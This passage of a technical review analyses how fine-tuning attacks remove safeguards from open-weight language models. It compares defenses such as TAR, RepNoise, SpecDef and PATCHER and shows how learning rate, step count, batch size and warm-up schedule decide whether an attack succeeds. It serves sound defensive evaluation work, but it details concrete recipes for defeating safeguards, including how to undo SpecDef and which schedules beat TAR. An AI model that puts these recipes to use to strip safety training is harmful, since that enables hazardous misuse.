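| RepNoise | 52.5 / 4.8 | 70.1 / 12.6 | 79.0 / 24.9 | 80.2 / 23.5 | 75.5 / 24.7 |
| Lisa | 52.3 / 4.0 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 77.3 / 24.7 |
| LDIFS | 53.2 / 4.0 | 56.1 / 4.8 | 59.0 / 5.4 | 68.5 / 6.1 | 78.5 / 14.1 |
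| Antidote | 53.5 / 4.1 | 61.8 / 11.2 | 65.6 / 17.5 | 65.3 / 16.1 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

Lisa and LDIFS both act during fine-tuning to keep the model close to its original, safe state. Lisa alternates between the customer's data and safety data, while LDIFS penalizes changes in the model's activations. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, LDIFS had a harmful score 21 points below that of ordinary safety training, but much of this apparent protection came from the model learning very little. It solved only 5.4 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 23.1 percent for ordinary safety training. By 10⁻³, LDIFS's advantage in harmful score had shrunk to about one point and Lisa's to less than three.

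More training had a similar effect. When training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ increased from one epoch to 40, Lisa's harmful score rose from 55.4 to 75.0 and LDIFS's from 56.7 to 72.4. With ordinary safety training, the score stayed between 76.5 and 79.9.

Huang and colleagues conclude that existing defenses fail at large learning rates, but in their results RepNoise had no real advantage even at the two lowest rates, where its harmful score was within about half a point of that of ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning, their own method, Antidote, deletes the weights that matter most for harmful answers. At learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and above, it kept the harmful score 11 to 15 points below that of ordinary safety training. A company can apply Antidote to models on its own servers, but it doesn't protect downloadable weights, because an attacker would skip this step.

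Evaluators therefore have to check that the attack works on the undefended baseline at the same learning rate, but this check isn't sufficient. At 10⁻⁶, the biology attack succeeded on the undefended Llama model in 93 steps but fell short of the target on RepNoise. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, it defeated RepNoise in 40 steps. Evaluators also have to look for the rate that works best against each defense, which may differ from the best rate against the baseline.

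### When the rate rises beyond the tested range

Rosati and colleagues knew that higher learning rates could defeat RepNoise, and they warn in a footnote that strong attacks with a thorough search over settings can succeed. Their original tests showed little sign of a weakness at higher rates, however. With 1,000 attack examples, the harmfulness score rose only from 0.08 to 0.11 as the learning rate increased from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁵.

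RepNoise withstood learning rates up to 8 × 10⁻⁵ in the 2024 tests, but that result doesn't carry over to other models and tasks. In the later biology tests, it failed at 5 × 10⁻⁶, a sixth of the lowest rate tested in 2024. The two results don't contradict each other, because the model, the training data and the measure of success were all different.

Some defenses work best against attacks that use the same learning rate as their training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which repeatedly simulates a 300-step attack and records how it changed the weights. It then trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests when those changes are added to its current weights. The simulated attacks use full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

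The main tests used the same rate, with 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The paper also tried three higher rates. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, fully answered, averaged over three test sets. Vaccine, included for comparison, disturbs a model's activations during safety training so that the model learns to tolerate later changes.

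| Learning rate | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 51 | 64 | 21 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 65 | 45 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 80 | 68 | 64 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 70 | 77 | 59 |

Doubling the learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ more than doubled PATCHER's score and cut its advantage over ordinary safety training from 30 points to about 13. PATCHER still had the lowest score at every rate, but an attacker who used 5 × 10⁻⁵ would have obtained answers to almost two-thirds of the harmful requests. The paper acknowledges this weakness and suggests simulating attacks at several rates during defense training.

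Simulating attacks at several learning rates may not be enough. The same study's version of TAR trained against three rates, and its models still answered more than 80 percent of the harmful requests at every rate in the table. That was worse than ordinary safety training, though the researchers had shortened TAR's training to match the other methods' budgets.

Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training at three of the four learning rates and better at 5 × 10⁻⁵. A study that tested only 5 × 10⁻⁵ could have presented Vaccine as a successful defense. The averages at 10⁻⁵ come from five seeds, but the paper gives no spread for the other rates, so Vaccine's better result at 5 × 10⁻⁵ could be partly due to chance.

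Higher rates can also weaken a defense against accidental damage from harmless training. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama-2 model before and after safety training and identified the main directions in which its weights had changed. Their method, Low-Rank Extrapolation (LoX), pushes the weights further in those directions without additional training. They then fine-tuned the model on GSM8K and on Dolly, a collection of general instructions and answers, and counted how many of 100 harmful requests it fulfilled.

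At Perin and colleagues' default settings, LoX reduced this number from 11 to 0 after training on GSM8K and from 52 to 7 after training on Dolly. They then tested two learning rates on each dataset for six epochs. LoX helped at both rates on Dolly and at 5 × 10⁻⁵ on GSM8K. When they doubled the GSM8K rate to 10⁻⁴, the model with LoX did no better than the baseline after the first and sixth epochs, and it did worse after the second.

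LoX's benefit on Dolly shrank with stronger training. When Perin and colleagues chose the most helpful model from each set of runs, the one without LoX fulfilled 60 harmful requests and the one with LoX fulfilled 33. Both models were trained at 5 × 10⁻⁵ rather than the default 2 × 10⁻⁵, and for more epochs. These tests used only benign data. Perin and colleagues also attacked LoX with harmful data, but at only one learning rate, so we can't tell from the sweep at which rates LoX would fail against someone trying to remove the model's safeguards.

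### When the rate is too high

An attack can also fail because the learning rate is too high. In the PATCHER study, the harmful score fell when the learning rate rose from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, both for PATCHER and for ordinary safety training, probably because the higher rate damaged the models. The judge counted only answers that completely fulfilled the harmful request, and a model that has lost some of its ability to write coherently will produce fewer of them.

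A low harmfulness score at a high learning rate can mean that the defense worked or that the attack destroyed the model. Evaluators can distinguish the two by measuring the model's general ability after the attack, and some limit how much of that ability an attack may sacrifice. The attacker has failed at that rate in either case, but a damaged model is little evidence that the defense holds at lower rates. If the undefended baseline also breaks down, the failure can't be credited to the defense.

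Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried to turn this kind of failure into a defense. Their method, Spectral Deformation (SpecDef), is meant to make every useful learning rate too high. It builds on the standard result that 1/L is a safe learning rate for gradient descent if the curvature of the loss never exceeds L. On a quadratic loss with curvature L, training diverges above 2/L, as in the worked example, so raising L lowers the highest stable rate.

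A related formula says that gradient descent can bring the size of the gradient below a target ε within

(L × d / ε)² steps

where d is the distance from the starting weights to a point where the gradient is zero. Doubling L makes this number four times larger. The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, so a larger value doesn't prove that every run will take longer. The instability at high rates is the more convincing part of the argument.

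The paper rejects other ways to slow training. A developer could try to trap the model at a point from which gradient descent can't escape, but such points are rare and hard to find. Moving the starting weights far from harmful ones has not worked in practice. If the developer makes the loss flatter, the attacker can compensate with a higher learning rate, as in the worked example. The remaining option is to make the loss steeper.

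SpecDef does this by changing the weight matrices. Every matrix has a set of directions, each with a number called a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix stretches its input in that direction. SpecDef chooses five layers at random, multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each by a large number α, and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change. The model's outputs stay the same, apart from small numerical errors. Even with α at one billion, scores on standard tests of ability changed by no more than one point.

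A model with two weights shows why this makes training unstable. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, with both equal to 1. If SpecDef changes a to 1,000 and b to 0.001, the product is still 1, but a small change in b now affects the output 1,000 times as much. For an input of 1, the curvature of the loss in the direction of b rises from 1 to 1,000,000. If only b is trained, the highest stable rate for gradient descent falls from 2 to 0.000002. AdamW is also affected, because at a rate of 10⁻⁵ its first step moves b by about 10⁻⁵, which now changes the output by 1 percent instead of 0.001 percent.

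The defense is meant to push the highest stable learning rate below the lowest rate at which the model can learn. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues say that many language models stop learning at rates below about 10⁻⁶, and they suggest one million as a starting value for α. However, their undefended Llama model learned the biology material in 93 steps at 10⁻⁶, so the lower limit for that model is probably below 10⁻⁶.

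The biology test applied SpecDef to the model that had already gone through ELM. With α at 10,000, every run diverged within about ten steps at all five learning rates, and the models scored no better than guessing. A run counted as diverged when its perplexity had doubled. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so doubling it means the loss rose by about 0.69. The tables record the number of steps until a run either reaches the target or diverges, so "10 steps" can mean that the run reached the target very quickly or that it diverged almost immediately.

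Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails gave less consistent results. Each cell in the table gives the average number of steps and the average final harmfulness score.

| Learning rate | No SpecDef | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 293 steps, 62% | 33 steps, 67%; some diverged | 13 steps, 62%; some diverged | 10 steps, 4%; all diverged |
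| 10⁻⁵ | 63 steps, 65% | 13 steps, 62%; some diverged | 10 steps, 27%; some diverged | 10 steps, 3%; all diverged |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 steps, 75% | 10 steps, 25%; some diverged | 10 steps, 16%; all diverged | 10 steps, 3%; all diverged |

At the lowest rate, a moderate α helped the attacker. With α at 1,000, the average run ended after 33 steps instead of 293, and the average score was still above 60 percent. This happened for the same reason as the instability. Each update has a larger effect on the output, which speeds up training as long as the updates aren't too large. With α at 10,000, the attack still often worked at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, even though that α would have looked sufficient in an evaluation run only at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Of the α values in this table, only one million made every run diverge.

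SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because it makes training unstable whatever the data. It therefore fails the condition Rosati and colleagues set for RepNoise, that a defended model should remain trainable on ordinary tasks.

The same paper proves that an attacker can undo this kind of defense. Under assumptions that fit most standard networks, a developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. An attacker can then replace each layer with k layers, which reduces the largest singular value, M, to its k-th root. If M is one million and k is 3, the new value is 100. The number of extra layers grows in proportion to k, so the attacker has to train a larger model but can train it at normal speed.

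Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured how much undoing SpecDef enlarges a model, using one with 360 million parameters and the defense applied to all its layers. The model became about four times larger when α was 100,000 and about ten times larger when α was 10 million. In the second case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A tenfold increase would be a much bigger obstacle with a large model, though a well-funded attacker could still afford it. The researchers see SpecDef as useful for preventing people from removing safeguards by accident, but they rule out this approach as a guarantee of security against determined attackers.

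## Steps, examples and batch size: how long the attacker trains

A defense that survives a short attack can fail under a longer one, and only the attacker decides how long to train. Attacks at low learning rates need more steps. Papers measure attack length in different units, so an attack that looks long in one unit can look short in another.

### Four ways to measure an attack's length

An evaluator can measure an attack by its training steps, the number of distinct examples, the number of passes through them, or the compute used. Multiplying the steps by the batch size gives the number of examples processed, counting repeats. Dividing that by the number of distinct examples gives the number of passes.

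The table compares two attacks after 1,000 steps. Zloczower and colleagues trained on 9,000 harmful answers, while one of the original attacks on TAR used 6,046 biology texts.

| | Attack by Zloczower and colleagues | Attack on TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Batch size | 8 | 64 |
| Examples processed | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| Distinct examples used | 8,000 | 6,046 |
| Passes through the data | 0.9 | 10.6 |

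In the same number of steps, the TAR attack processed eight times as many examples but had fewer different ones.

Examples also vary in length. In one of the datasets that Tamirisa and colleagues used to attack TAR, each text has at most 256 tokens. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a framework for comparing defenses, uses texts from the same source but allows up to 2,048 tokens each. A batch of 64 short texts can therefore contain as many tokens (16,384) as a batch of eight long ones.

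Computing power depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens. A common approximation for full fine-tuning is

arithmetic operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

LoRA needs roughly a third less compute than full fine-tuning because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. The compute formula doesn't include the number of steps, so an attacker can split the same text into many small batches or a few large ones and use about the same amount of compute.

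Which measure matters most depends on the attacker's goal. A small set of examples may be enough to remove refusals, since the knowledge is still in the model. Teaching a model facts it never learned requires texts that contain those facts, and repeating a small set won't supply facts that aren't in it.

### What batch size changes

The gradient on a batch is the average of the gradients on its examples, which makes it a noisy estimate of the gradient on the whole dataset. If the gradients for one weight have a standard deviation of σ across examples, the average over a batch of B random examples has a standard deviation of

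σ / √B

Raising the batch size from 8 to 64 cuts the noise in the gradient estimate by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Suppose the true gradient for a weight is 0.001 and the standard deviation across examples, σ, is 0.01. The estimate then has the wrong sign in about 39 percent of batches of 8 and 21 percent of batches of 64.

AdamW divides by the typical size of the recent gradients, noise included. Its average movement per step in the right direction is therefore roughly

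η × μ / √(μ² + σ²/B)

where η is the learning rate and μ the true gradient. In the example, this comes to 0.27η for a batch size of 8 and 0.62η for a batch size of 64. If both attacks run for the same number of steps, the larger batch moves the weight more than twice as far. If both process the same 64 examples, the smaller batch allows eight steps instead of one and moves it 3.5 times as far.

A larger batch can make an attack stronger if the evaluator fixes the number of steps, or weaker if the evaluator fixes the amount of data. With a batch size of 64 and the same three passes, the 3,375-step attack by Zloczower and colleagues would have had only 422 steps. A defense might survive the shorter attack just because the weights had moved less. Developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size to compensate for having fewer steps.

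Tests of batch size usually also change the number of examples processed. In the final version of the TAR evaluation, every attack ran for 500 steps but batch sizes varied, so the attacks processed between 16,000 and 64,000 examples. A difference between their results could therefore come from less noisy gradients or from more training.

### Six defenses under longer training

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker simply keeps going. They applied six defenses to each of four open-weight chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β:

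- Vaccine disturbs the model's activations during safety training.
- VAA disturbs the weights instead, and concentrates on the safety examples that the model currently handles worst.
- SAM-unlearning trains the model to unlearn harmful answers even when its weights shift slightly. It originally targeted biology knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to harmful requests.
- Booster simulates one step of harmful training and penalizes any progress the step makes.
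- CTRAP also simulates one harmful step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary prompts with a fixed error token. Harmful training should then ruin the model.
- SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this should damage its ability to follow instructions.

The researchers attacked the 24 defended models and the four undefended baselines with LoRA at peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. There were 84 runs of 3,375 steps each, 72 of them on defended models. In each run they saved 21 checkpoints, or copies of the weights, close together at first and farther apart later. At every checkpoint, they used the StrongREJECT judge to score the model's answers to 1,000 harmful prompts from 0 to 1. They also measured general ability as the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests totaling 600 questions.

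Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 defended runs. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The defenses made almost no difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

Some other runs at the highest rate ended quite differently:

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | General ability, start to end |
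|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr was the one clear success, and it also stayed below 0.069 at the two lower learning rates. However, a developer would have had to release a much less capable model to get this protection. Before the attack, the defended model scored 0.425 for general ability, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr.

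VAA on Qwen3 also gave the attacker a poor result, because the final model's general ability was about the same as guessing on four-option questions. CTRAP is meant to have this effect, but on Zephyr the attack lowered general ability by only seven points and left the model very harmful.

The figure of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it sounds because it counts any increase, including one of 0.022. The comparison with the undefended baseline is more informative. On Llama-3.1, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the baseline, which is hard to attribute to differences between seeds because those would tend to spread the scores apart.

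Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of the defenses delay the attack without preventing it. But they also report that harmfulness usually rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model, so in those runs the defense can't have delayed the attack by much. The first pass ended at step 1,125, so many of the defenses had weakened before the attacker began repeating examples.

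The study used one seed, one dataset and one training objective. Its three learning rates are different attacks, so they don't count as repeats. The researchers varied how long the attacker trained but not how many distinct examples the attacker had. They also used the same 600 questions to choose the settings for four of the defenses, which could make those defenses look better at preserving general ability than they are. The early checkpoints fall inside the warm-up, so they don't show how little training a shorter attack would need.

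### Does each defense assume a limited attacker?

Zloczower and colleagues also offer an explanation for why longer training should work. They reviewed 15 defenses and sorted them into four types by what each one protects. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning protect a region around the released model. In simplified form, they minimize

max L_align(θ + δ), for all changes δ within a limit

where θ stands for the weights and L_align is low when the model is safe and useful. The limit may apply to the weights or to the activations. Booster, CTRAP and TAR look ahead instead, and minimize

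L_align(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

where θ′ is the model after a short simulated attack, R penalizes an outcome the defender doesn't want, and λ sets its importance. RepNoise removes information from the activations that the model has when the defense is trained. SDD ties harmful progress to a loss of general ability. In every case, Zloczower and colleagues argue, the training covers only a limited attacker, and nothing maintains the protection after release.

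Suppose a defense keeps a model safe as long as no weight moves by more than 0.01. At a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, AdamW moves a weight by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per step, so the attacker needs at least 334 steps to exceed that limit. A developer who tests the defense for 300 steps would find no weakness.

This argument shows that the defenses aren't guaranteed to work beyond their limits, but they may still work there, since training often affects cases it didn't cover. The best evidence on this comes from Tamirisa and colleagues, who trained versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps. Versions trained against longer simulated attacks kept the real attacker's loss higher, and for longer.

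The number of attack steps simulated in the defense's training therefore affects how long the protection lasts, as Zloczower and colleagues would predict. But the protection lasted much longer than the simulation. With 64 simulated steps, the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps in all five repeats, nearly eight times the length of the simulation. After that, results varied more between repeats. PATCHER, which simulates 300-step attacks, also kept a clear advantage after 2,000 steps at the learning rate it had trained against.

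The six-defense experiment is a fairly easy test of the argument. Booster and CTRAP simulate only one attack step, so an attack of 3,375 steps is far longer than any they trained against. Zloczower and colleagues didn't test TAR or any defense of RepNoise's type. Their explanation also doesn't account for VAA's results. VAA protects the same kind of region on every model, but it held on Zephyr and weakened on the others.

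Longer simulated attacks might make defenses last longer, but they require more computing power from the developer, and the attacker can respond by training longer still. The developer has to run a simulated attack in every round of defense training, 750 in TAR's case, while the attacker only has to run the final attack.

### Budgets in published attacks

O'Brien and colleagues compared how long earlier researchers had trained models when trying to recover hazardous biology knowledge. They counted ten such papers on models with at least a billion weights, of which four used at most 20 steps. Łucki and colleagues ran the most steps, 3,000, but with a batch size of one. Deeb and Roger used up to 1,570 steps and a batch size of four.

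| Paper | Most distinct examples | Largest batch size | Most steps | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The papers rank very differently by steps than by examples processed. Łucki and colleagues ran three times as many steps as Qi and colleagues but processed at most a twentieth as many examples. The last column gives upper limits, because a paper's largest batch and longest run may belong to different attacks.

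O'Brien and colleagues say that their attacks were the largest by every measure they compared except batch size. Whether this is true depends on which version of the TAR paper is included. If the two 5,000-step attacks in the 2024 version used a batch size of 64, like the attacks on the same kind of data in the final version, each processed 320,000 texts, twice as many as in O'Brien and colleagues' attacks. However, those texts were short and totaled at most 82 million tokens per attack, compared with 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' attacks.

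O'Brien and colleagues used the 305-million-token attacks to test their filtered models. They trained for two passes at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The models substantially resisted the attacks for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models with defenses added after training. The attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing material. Filtering doesn't fit any of the four types that Zloczower and colleagues describe, because it doesn't involve a simulated attack or a protected region.

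Filtering seems to help much less when the attacker wants a behavior rather than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. The researchers trained it to comply with harmful requests, using 3,900 examples for five passes, or 1,218 steps. It was only slightly more resistant than a similar model trained on unfiltered data.

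Even the longest of these attacks was small compared with training a model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as in the attack. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That time estimate looks optimistic for an attack like this one, which took about 1.7 hours per 1,000 steps, but the cost is still low. Getting suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle, though the paper says it is unclear how big.

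### Claimed resistance and outside tests

Defenses tend to look weaker when outside researchers test them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that papers often claim a defense resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In outside tests, the best defenses have lasted only several hundred steps, and ordinary safety training has failed within dozens.

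Part of this gap could come from measuring training in different units. Ten thousand examples make 1,250 steps at a batch size of 8 but only 156 at a batch size of 64. A defense could therefore withstand 10,000 examples in its developers' tests and fail after 300 steps in someone else's without the two results contradicting each other.

Qi and colleagues used the TAR developers' batch sizes and learning rate, so counting steps rather than examples doesn't explain why TAR's claimed resistance fell from thousands of steps to hundreds. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that results at 1,000 steps vary with the order of the data, and the final version of their paper averages each attack's results over three seeds.

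The 10,000-step result for filtered data also comes from the defense's developers. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, who did not develop it, needed only 126 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ to push a filtered model past 60 percent on WMDP-Bio. The two groups used similar learning rates, which do not obviously explain such a large difference in step count.

Differences in scoring may explain more of the gap between the two results. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, and that three other models could all answer 405 of its 1,273 questions from the answer choices alone. They therefore excluded such questions when they measured resistance. A score of 60 percent on the full test is higher than the 52.8 percent that their unfiltered model scored before any attack, so the later attack may have taught the model to exploit these shortcuts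 as well as some biology. It may also have used more effective training data. Until someone runs both attacks with the same scoring, 10,000 steps is best read as the result for one type of attack at one learning rate.

### Measuring the whole run

A score taken only at the end of an attack doesn't show how long a defense lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed address this by testing the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point t they calculate

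TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

TRS stands for tamper resistance score. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They then add up the area under this curve to get the tamper resistance integral, or TRI:

TRI = ∫ TRS(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

where T is the length of the attack. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they must also divide the area by T.

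For example, suppose two models have a constant capability of 0.6, and the attack lowers the safety of both from 0.7 to 0.3. The TRI is about 0.40 for the model whose safety drops between steps 400 and 500, and about 0.20 for the one whose safety drops in the first 100 steps. Testing only at the end would give the same result for both.

Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model without any special defense, scored highest of the 11 models, at 0.358. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. A Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during safety training, scored 0.321. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text.

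TAR's low score is partly a result of how the TRI works. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8 percent of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. Its average capability, 0.144, was also below guessing. This is a bad outcome for anyone who wants to use the model, including the attacker, who is left with a useless one. Tamirisa and colleagues accept such damage because they consider it the attacker's job to preserve the model's abilities. The TRI gives a low score both when an attack succeeds and when it destroys the model, so it can't by itself show which defense is harder to remove.

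The area under the curve also weights every part of the run equally, but an attacker can keep only the most useful checkpoint. The separate safety and capability curves that Dahlgren and Muhamed also publish are therefore more informative than the single number.

The undefended Llama 3.1 model had a TRI of 0.314 with a batch size of 8 and 0.292 with a batch size of 4. The paper describes this difference as small because the scores of the 11 models differ by as much as 0.213. But it is more than four times the 0.005 gap between the undefended model and the same model with latent adversarial training. With only 100 questions per test, a gap of 0.005 doesn't show that the defense helped. The experiment also doesn't show how batch size affects a defended model.

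### Doubling the budget

Researchers who study image classifiers have faced a similar problem for longer. Their attacks make small changes to an image over many rounds of gradient descent until the classifier mislabels it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of rounds and continuing until the curve levels off. They also suggest doubling the number of rounds as a check. If the attack does better, the original test was too short. They note that few realistic attackers could run 100 rounds but not 1,000.

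*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a defended group of image classifiers whose developers had reported 48.4 percent accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 20 percent with 50 rounds and to 10 percent with 250. Further rounds made no difference, so the attack had passed the check. Yet repeating it three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7 percent, and a different kind of attack lowered it to zero. A curve that has leveled off shows that more rounds of the same attack won't help, but another attack may still succeed.

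The check needs a few changes for fine-tuning attacks. Longer training doesn't always produce a more harmful model. With VAA on Qwen3, for example, harmfulness peaked and then fell. Evaluators should therefore compare the most harmful checkpoint that is still capable, not just the last one. They should also run the longer attack from the beginning instead of continuing the shorter one, because a learning-rate schedule stretched over 2,000 steps differs from one planned for 1,000. They can double the training by repeating the same examples or by adding new ones, and these may give different results when the attacker is trying to teach the model knowledge it lacks.

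Doubling the step count once may not be enough. In TAR's case, the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps in every repeat and became less predictable by 1,000, so doubling from 250 to 500 steps would have made the defense look stable. Doubling again to 1,000, with several seeds, would have revealed the problem. Testing 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps takes 15,500 steps per seed, less than twice as many as the longest run alone.

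## Warm-up, decay and optimizer: how the first updates can decide the result

Two attacks with the same data, peak learning rate and number of steps can end differently if their learning rate schedules differ. In the clearest example, Qi and colleagues changed the schedule of one of the original attacks on TAR's biology model, and the attack went from sometimes failing to consistently succeeding.

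### Two schedules for the same attack

Both versions of the attack used full fine-tuning on the same hazardous biology texts, with AdamW, a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 64 and 1,000 steps. The original version raised the learning rate over 30 warm-up steps and then held it constant. The new version raised it over 100 steps and then lowered it by cosine decay. Qi and colleagues estimate that each version took about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, so the new one did not use more computing power.

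The final WMDP-Bio score varied widely between seeds with the original schedule. With the new one, the attack reliably recovered most of the accuracy that TAR had removed, and it recovered even more with the standard Hugging Face trainer.

The new schedule also worked with milder data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 42,426 biology texts that TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had classed as ordinary, and it again regained most of its accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Qi and colleagues argue that the model must have kept its hazardous knowledge, because such texts shouldn't teach it. However, some of the texts may still have been relevant, because Tamirisa and colleagues had used a language model to sort them by whether they concerned cellular biology. Tamirisa and colleagues had also attacked TAR with these texts, using 500 steps and no warm-up, and accuracy stayed at 24 percent. The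 two attacks also differ in length, so the schedule may not explain the whole difference.

Qi and colleagues found that the loss shot up within the first few steps in two of the original attacks, one with no warm-up and one with 30 warm-up steps. The scale of their loss chart runs to 50, and any loss above about 11.76 is worse than random guessing. Under the new schedule, the loss fell smoothly to near zero.

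The gradient's norm, which measures its overall size, also became extremely large during the first steps of the original attacks, on a chart whose scale runs to 2,500. Qi and colleagues suspect that this gradient explosion caused large, unintended changes to the weights, which broke the model before it could learn anything. A longer warm-up would prevent this by keeping the first updates small. In the main text they write only that TAR's effectiveness "may rely on" this instability, but in the appendix they call it the key reason that TAR works.

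### How far the weights can move

Because AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, the sum of the learning rates gives a rough limit on how far a weight can travel. During a linear warm-up of w steps to a peak of η, the sum over the first n steps is

η × n(n + 1) / 2w

With a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the learning rates over the first 30 steps sum to 6 × 10⁻⁴ with no warm-up, 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ with 30 warm-up steps and 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ with 100. The table gives the sums, in units of 10⁻⁴, at other points in a 1,000-step run.

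| Steps completed | No warm-up, constant rate | 30 warm-up steps, constant rate | 100 warm-up steps, cosine decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 197 | 100 |

The schedules differ most at the start. After five steps, the original attack, which had no warm-up, could have moved a weight 33 times as far as the attack with 100 warm-up steps. After 1,000 steps, it could have moved a weight only twice as far. The attack with warm-up worked reliably even though it could move weights only about half as far in total, so larger total movement can't explain its success.

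Programs differ slightly in where they start the warm-up. In the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, the first step has a learning rate of zero, so it leaves the weights unchanged. Starting the TAR schedules this way would lower the 30-step sums to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ and 8.7 × 10⁻⁵.

Many papers set the warm-up as a share of the run, often 10 percent, so a longer run also has a longer warm-up. A 500-step run has 50 warm-up steps, and a 1,000-step run has 100. At the same peak learning rate, the longer run's weights can move only half as far in the first 30 steps. If the attack succeeds in the longer run but not the shorter one, the cause could be the extra training or the slower warm-up. An evaluator can separate the two by keeping the number of warm-up steps fixed.

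### What a large gradient does under AdamW

Qi and colleagues' explanation would fit SGD, which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. It doesn't quite fit AdamW, whose first step moves each weight by about η however large the gradient is. For a model with 8 billion weights, the first update at 2 × 10⁻⁵ has an overall length of

2 × 10⁻⁵ × √(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8

and this is the same for a gradient norm of 1 as for a norm of 2,500. Later updates have a limit too. With the usual constants, and ignoring weight decay, none of the first 30 updates can move a weight by more than about 1.3 times the peak learning rate, however the gradients behave. The exploding gradients therefore can't have caused unusually large updates to individual weights.

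Large gradients can still be a sign of trouble, because they mean that the loss is steep and an ordinary update may have an outsized effect. Suppose a weight is 5 × 10⁻⁶ from the bottom of a steep valley in the loss. A first step of 2 × 10⁻⁵ carries it past the bottom and three times as far up the other side, measured by horizontal distance. If the valley is quadratic, the loss there is nine times as high. With a 100-step warm-up, the first step is only 2 × 10⁻⁷, which moves the weight slightly closer to the bottom. In a model with billions of weights, many such overshoots at once could produce the jump in loss that Qi and colleagues saw.

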